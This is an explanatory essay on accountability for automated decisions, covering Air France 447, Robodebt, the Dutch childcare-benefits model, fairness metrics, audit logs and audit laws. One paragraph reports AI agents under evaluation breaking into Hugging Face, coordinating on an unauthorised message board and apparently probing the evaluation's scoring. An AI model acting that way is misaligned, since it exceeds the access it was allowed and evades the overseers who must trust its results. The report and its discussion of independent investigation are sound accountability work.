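One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automatic systems. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

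American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, but Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, though not on this aircraft. The controls also gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so officially the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

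Elish saw the same pattern after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the woman, and the Volvo's own safety features, which might have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

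Elish argued that responsibility had stayed with the operator while much of the control had moved elsewhere. She did not claim that operators are blameless, and the safety driver had been looking down before the crash. A bank officer who has to approve every refusal is in a similar position to the operator's, and Green gave a similar warning about caseworkers.

The Therac-25 accidents were an exception, since the press blamed the machine rather than its operators. Elish noted that the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned. Operators seem less likely to be blamed when investigators have evidence before the public settles on an explanation.

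### Robodebt

Opacity may not be the main obstacle to accountability, since even a scheme with a simple rule can be hard to correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme, under which the government claimed repayments from current and former welfare recipients, used such a rule. It began with pilots in 2015, went fully online in September 2016 and continued in various forms until the government abandoned its central method in November 2019.

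Consider someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost her job. She earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits. Robodebt spread her earnings evenly over the year:

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The benefits she received while she was out of work now looked like overpayments. If the benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have ended her right to it (both figures are invented), the Department of Human Services would have claimed 13 × A$500 = A$6,500 and could have added a 10% penalty of A$650. The error does not cancel out over the year, because she received no benefits while she was working.

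Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that they would get help when they needed it. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

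The system was symbolic, and its central rule was easier to follow than the bank's loan formula. The later inquiry described the system as a set of fixed business rules that was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the inquiry, had warned about the mistake in 2017. He recalled thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

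### Why the scheme continued

A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who found that the department had withheld the rule from the people it affected and that officials had concealed its legal weakness from those who might have stopped it.

The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the debt. The first letter asked people to confirm their earnings for a period, often a whole year. Many did so because the total was right, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone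 through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

Anyone who wanted to object had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, ministers received a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change.

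The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was one of several bodies that could have intervened later. He examined Robodebt in 2017. The Department of Social Services first sent him a new opinion that supported averaging, without the 2014 advice. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave it to him with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. He decided not to question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers then used the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

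The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts, ruled several times that averaging alone did not prove that anyone owed money. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases without appealing, but continued averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, which made this easier. In August 2018, a law firm also concluded in draft advice that the method was not permissible, but the government did not have the advice finalised or act on it.

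The government backed down only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. For those four years, recipients were the people least able to see the rule, and the officials who could see it had a strong reason to keep quiet because the promised savings depended on the rule.

### Who answered for Robodebt

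The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) investigated six people the royal commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), a statement by the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, describes what they did. A former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. A former general manager at the Department of Human Services intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015, during preparation of the Cabinet submission.

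According to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026), the NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister. It referred no one for criminal charges. One woman called that decision "grossly disappointing". The welfare agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account without warning.

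Both adverse findings were for misleading other officials, not for averaging people's incomes. The NACC was looking for corruption, which is a narrower task than asking who should answer for a bad policy. The findings are a reason to require officials to answer a forum honestly and to keep records that can show when they have not.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits model

Around the same time, the Dutch tax authority was wrongly treating thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. Unlike Robodebt's rule, part of its process was opaque. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that learned from earlier applications and gave new ones a risk score. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no information about why the model had scored them so high.

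One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official or a parent who saw this in a list of reasons might have objected. Without reasons, the official did not know what to check and could easily take the high score itself as a sign of fraud.

Readable reasons for the model's output would not have solved the whole problem in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Fraud teams also targeted families without using the model, and the tax authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small error could force a family to repay its entire benefit. Officials and judges could read this rule, yet the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and that December the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

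### Testing outcomes by group

An auditor can often discover such faults from the results, without knowing how the system works. For Robodebt, she could have taken a few hundred debts at random, checked them against the people's payslips and counted how many were wrong. For the Dutch model, she could have compared how often it flagged Dutch citizens and foreigners.

The simplest group test compares rates. If a bank approves 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the ratio is 42 / 60 = 0.7. Guidelines that American agencies issued for employers in 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact and a reason to investigate further. A low ratio may reflect differences in income or debt rather than discrimination, which can also occur when the ratio is high.

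Comparing errors is usually more informative, but auditors then have to decide which errors matter. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, against 23% of white ones. The company replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both could be right. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that when groups reoffend at different rates, these forms of equality generally conflict:

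wrongly flagged share = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × s

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the system flags. Suppose v and s are both 0.6 for two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the system flags 30 of them and wrongly flags 20 of the 50 who don't, or 40%. In the second group, 30 people reoffend, and the system flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 70 who don't, or about 17%.

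Someone has to decide which kind of equality the law or fairness requires, and an organisation that makes this decision itself can pick the measure on which it scores best. Lenders have the further problem that they never learn whether a person they refused would have repaid.

### Records

To investigate a particular decision, an auditor needs a log made at the time. A useful log contains the data the system received, the version of the model, the output, the threshold, and the name of anyone who reviewed or changed the result. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and it requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short for someone who discovers the effects of a decision a year later, although keeping personal data longer also creates risks.

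Records of what people decided can matter more than records of what the software did. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Because it had both the February 2015 document and the March proposal, Commissioner Holmes could conclude that nobody closely involved could have believed that the need for legislation had disappeared in between. The commission recommended standards for documenting important decisions, and that agencies record why whenever they leave legal advice in draft.

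### Proving that a procedure was followed

A log helps only if the organisation has not altered it, and an organisation may refuse to publish its decision rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes how an organisation can prove that it fixed its rule in advance and applied the same rule to everyone, without disclosing it.

Before the bank makes any decisions, it publishes a commitment:

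C = H(rule, r)

H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can find a different text that gives the same string. The random number r stops outsiders from guessing likely formulas and testing each guess against C. The bank makes similar commitments to each applicant's data and score.

With each decision, the bank also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed score, without revealing anything else. If the bank had secretly raised the penalty to 30 for the refused applicant, giving her a score of 30, it could not have produced a valid proof, because the committed formula gives 40. If a court later orders the bank to disclose the rule and r, anyone can recompute C and check whether the bank has substituted another formula.

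Kroll and colleagues also dealt with decisions that involve chance, such as the American lottery for immigrant visas. An agency can commit to its random numbers in a way that keeps officials from choosing the winners and keeps applicants from predicting them.

The proof shows that the bank followed its rule, but not that the rule is lawful or the data are true. For example, the Australian government could have proved that it had correctly divided every recipient's income by 26. Kroll and colleagues therefore wanted organisations to design systems so that an overseer could also verify compliance with any legal requirements that can be stated precisely. The proofs take much more computing than the decisions themselves, so they are hard to use with large neural networks.

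### Auditors and the access they need

A company can look for faults before it releases a system. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, sets out a five-stage internal audit that draws on practices in industries such as aerospace and medical devices. The auditors first establish what the system is for and what harm it could do. They then identify who built it and whom it affects, collect documents about the data and the model, and test the system. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles, and the company decides whether to release the system and what to fix.

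Internal auditors can see training data and early designs that outsiders rarely see, and they can stop a product before it hurts anyone. But they work for the company, which may ignore them or keep their findings secret. An internal audit contributes to accountability only if someone outside the company can demand the results and act on them.

Outside auditors are more independent than internal ones but often have less access to the system. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that sending a system questions and reading its answers is not enough for a rigorous audit.

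| What the auditor can use | What she can check | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system's answers | Differences between groups and effects of changed inputs | Behaviour she did not think to test |
| The model's weights | Internal features, and old decisions if the inputs survive | Why the company chose its data and goals |
| Training data, documents and staff | Purpose, known faults and who approved the system | Anything nobody recorded or admits |

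The Ombudsman's 2017 review of Robodebt was in effect an outside audit, but the agency under review influenced what the Ombudsman saw and wrote. The royal commission recommended that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman and that his office log its communications with the agency it is investigating. It also recommended that the government publish the rules of automated systems for expert scrutiny and consider giving a body the power to audit them. The Australian Government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle.

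### Laws that require audits

Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The audits compare how often applicants of different sexes and races succeed. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover theirs. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, so a missing report is very weak evidence that a company broke the law.

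Illinois's SB 315 (2026) extends the idea of an audit duty to developers of the most capable AI models. Its value will depend on how independent the auditors are, what they can examine and who can act on their findings. New York's experience also suggests that the state should know which companies the duty covers, rather than let them decide for themselves.

Outside investigators can help establish what AI systems did, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on computers) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, published a brief independent investigation based on records of what the agents had done and written. It reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a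 board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The counts are firmer evidence than this judgment, because language models' written reasoning is often incomplete. Still, METR established how many agents had taken part without having to explain the models' weights, and the public had more than OpenAI's own description of an embarrassing failure. Although METR could not penalize OpenAI, it could give a court, a regulator or Hugging Face facts on which to question the company.

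### What audits miss

Audits based on samples tend to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, an auditor who checks 500 random decisions has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing no example of it. She would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An auditor can also compare a system with the wrong standard. An audit that checks only whether software does what its designers specified will pass a system that follows an outdated law. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that an Australian system unlawfully cancelled the benefits of 9,642 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law to require officials to consider each person's circumstances, but the agencies had not updated the software, and their quality checks missed this for more than two years.

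Auditors cannot examine systems they do not know about. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that an official review from October 2025 found that only four of 23 Australian agencies with authority to automate decisions disclosed that they did so. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from Tin Tức, says that Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026 that would make agencies tell people about automated decisions, explain the grounds for them and offer a review.

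The most important thing an audit leaves out is whether a particular decision was right. Even if an audit finds that a bank makes the wrong decision about only 2% of applicants, a refused applicant still does not know whether the bank was wrong about her. If her file contains another customer's missed payment, someone with the authority to reverse the refusal has to look up that payment.

In Australia's current system for assessing older people who need care at home, assessors enter information about a person and an algorithm sets the level of support. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, criticised the tool because assessors cannot change a result even when they think it is clinically wrong. He also found no meaningful public explanation of how it turns their answers into a result. iTnews' *Feds move to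 regulate automated decision-making* reports that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, and that the Senate had passed a bill to let assessors override the tool.

With Robodebt, by contrast, the appeals tribunal could cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but not the debts of everyone else the department had treated the same way. Tribunals and auditors therefore both need a way to pass on what they find. The royal commission recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions, so that other people could use them. When an auditor finds a general fault, the agency can reopen every decision it affected, as the employment department is now doing for the job seekers. To find the people affected, the agency needs a record of which rule it applied to whom.
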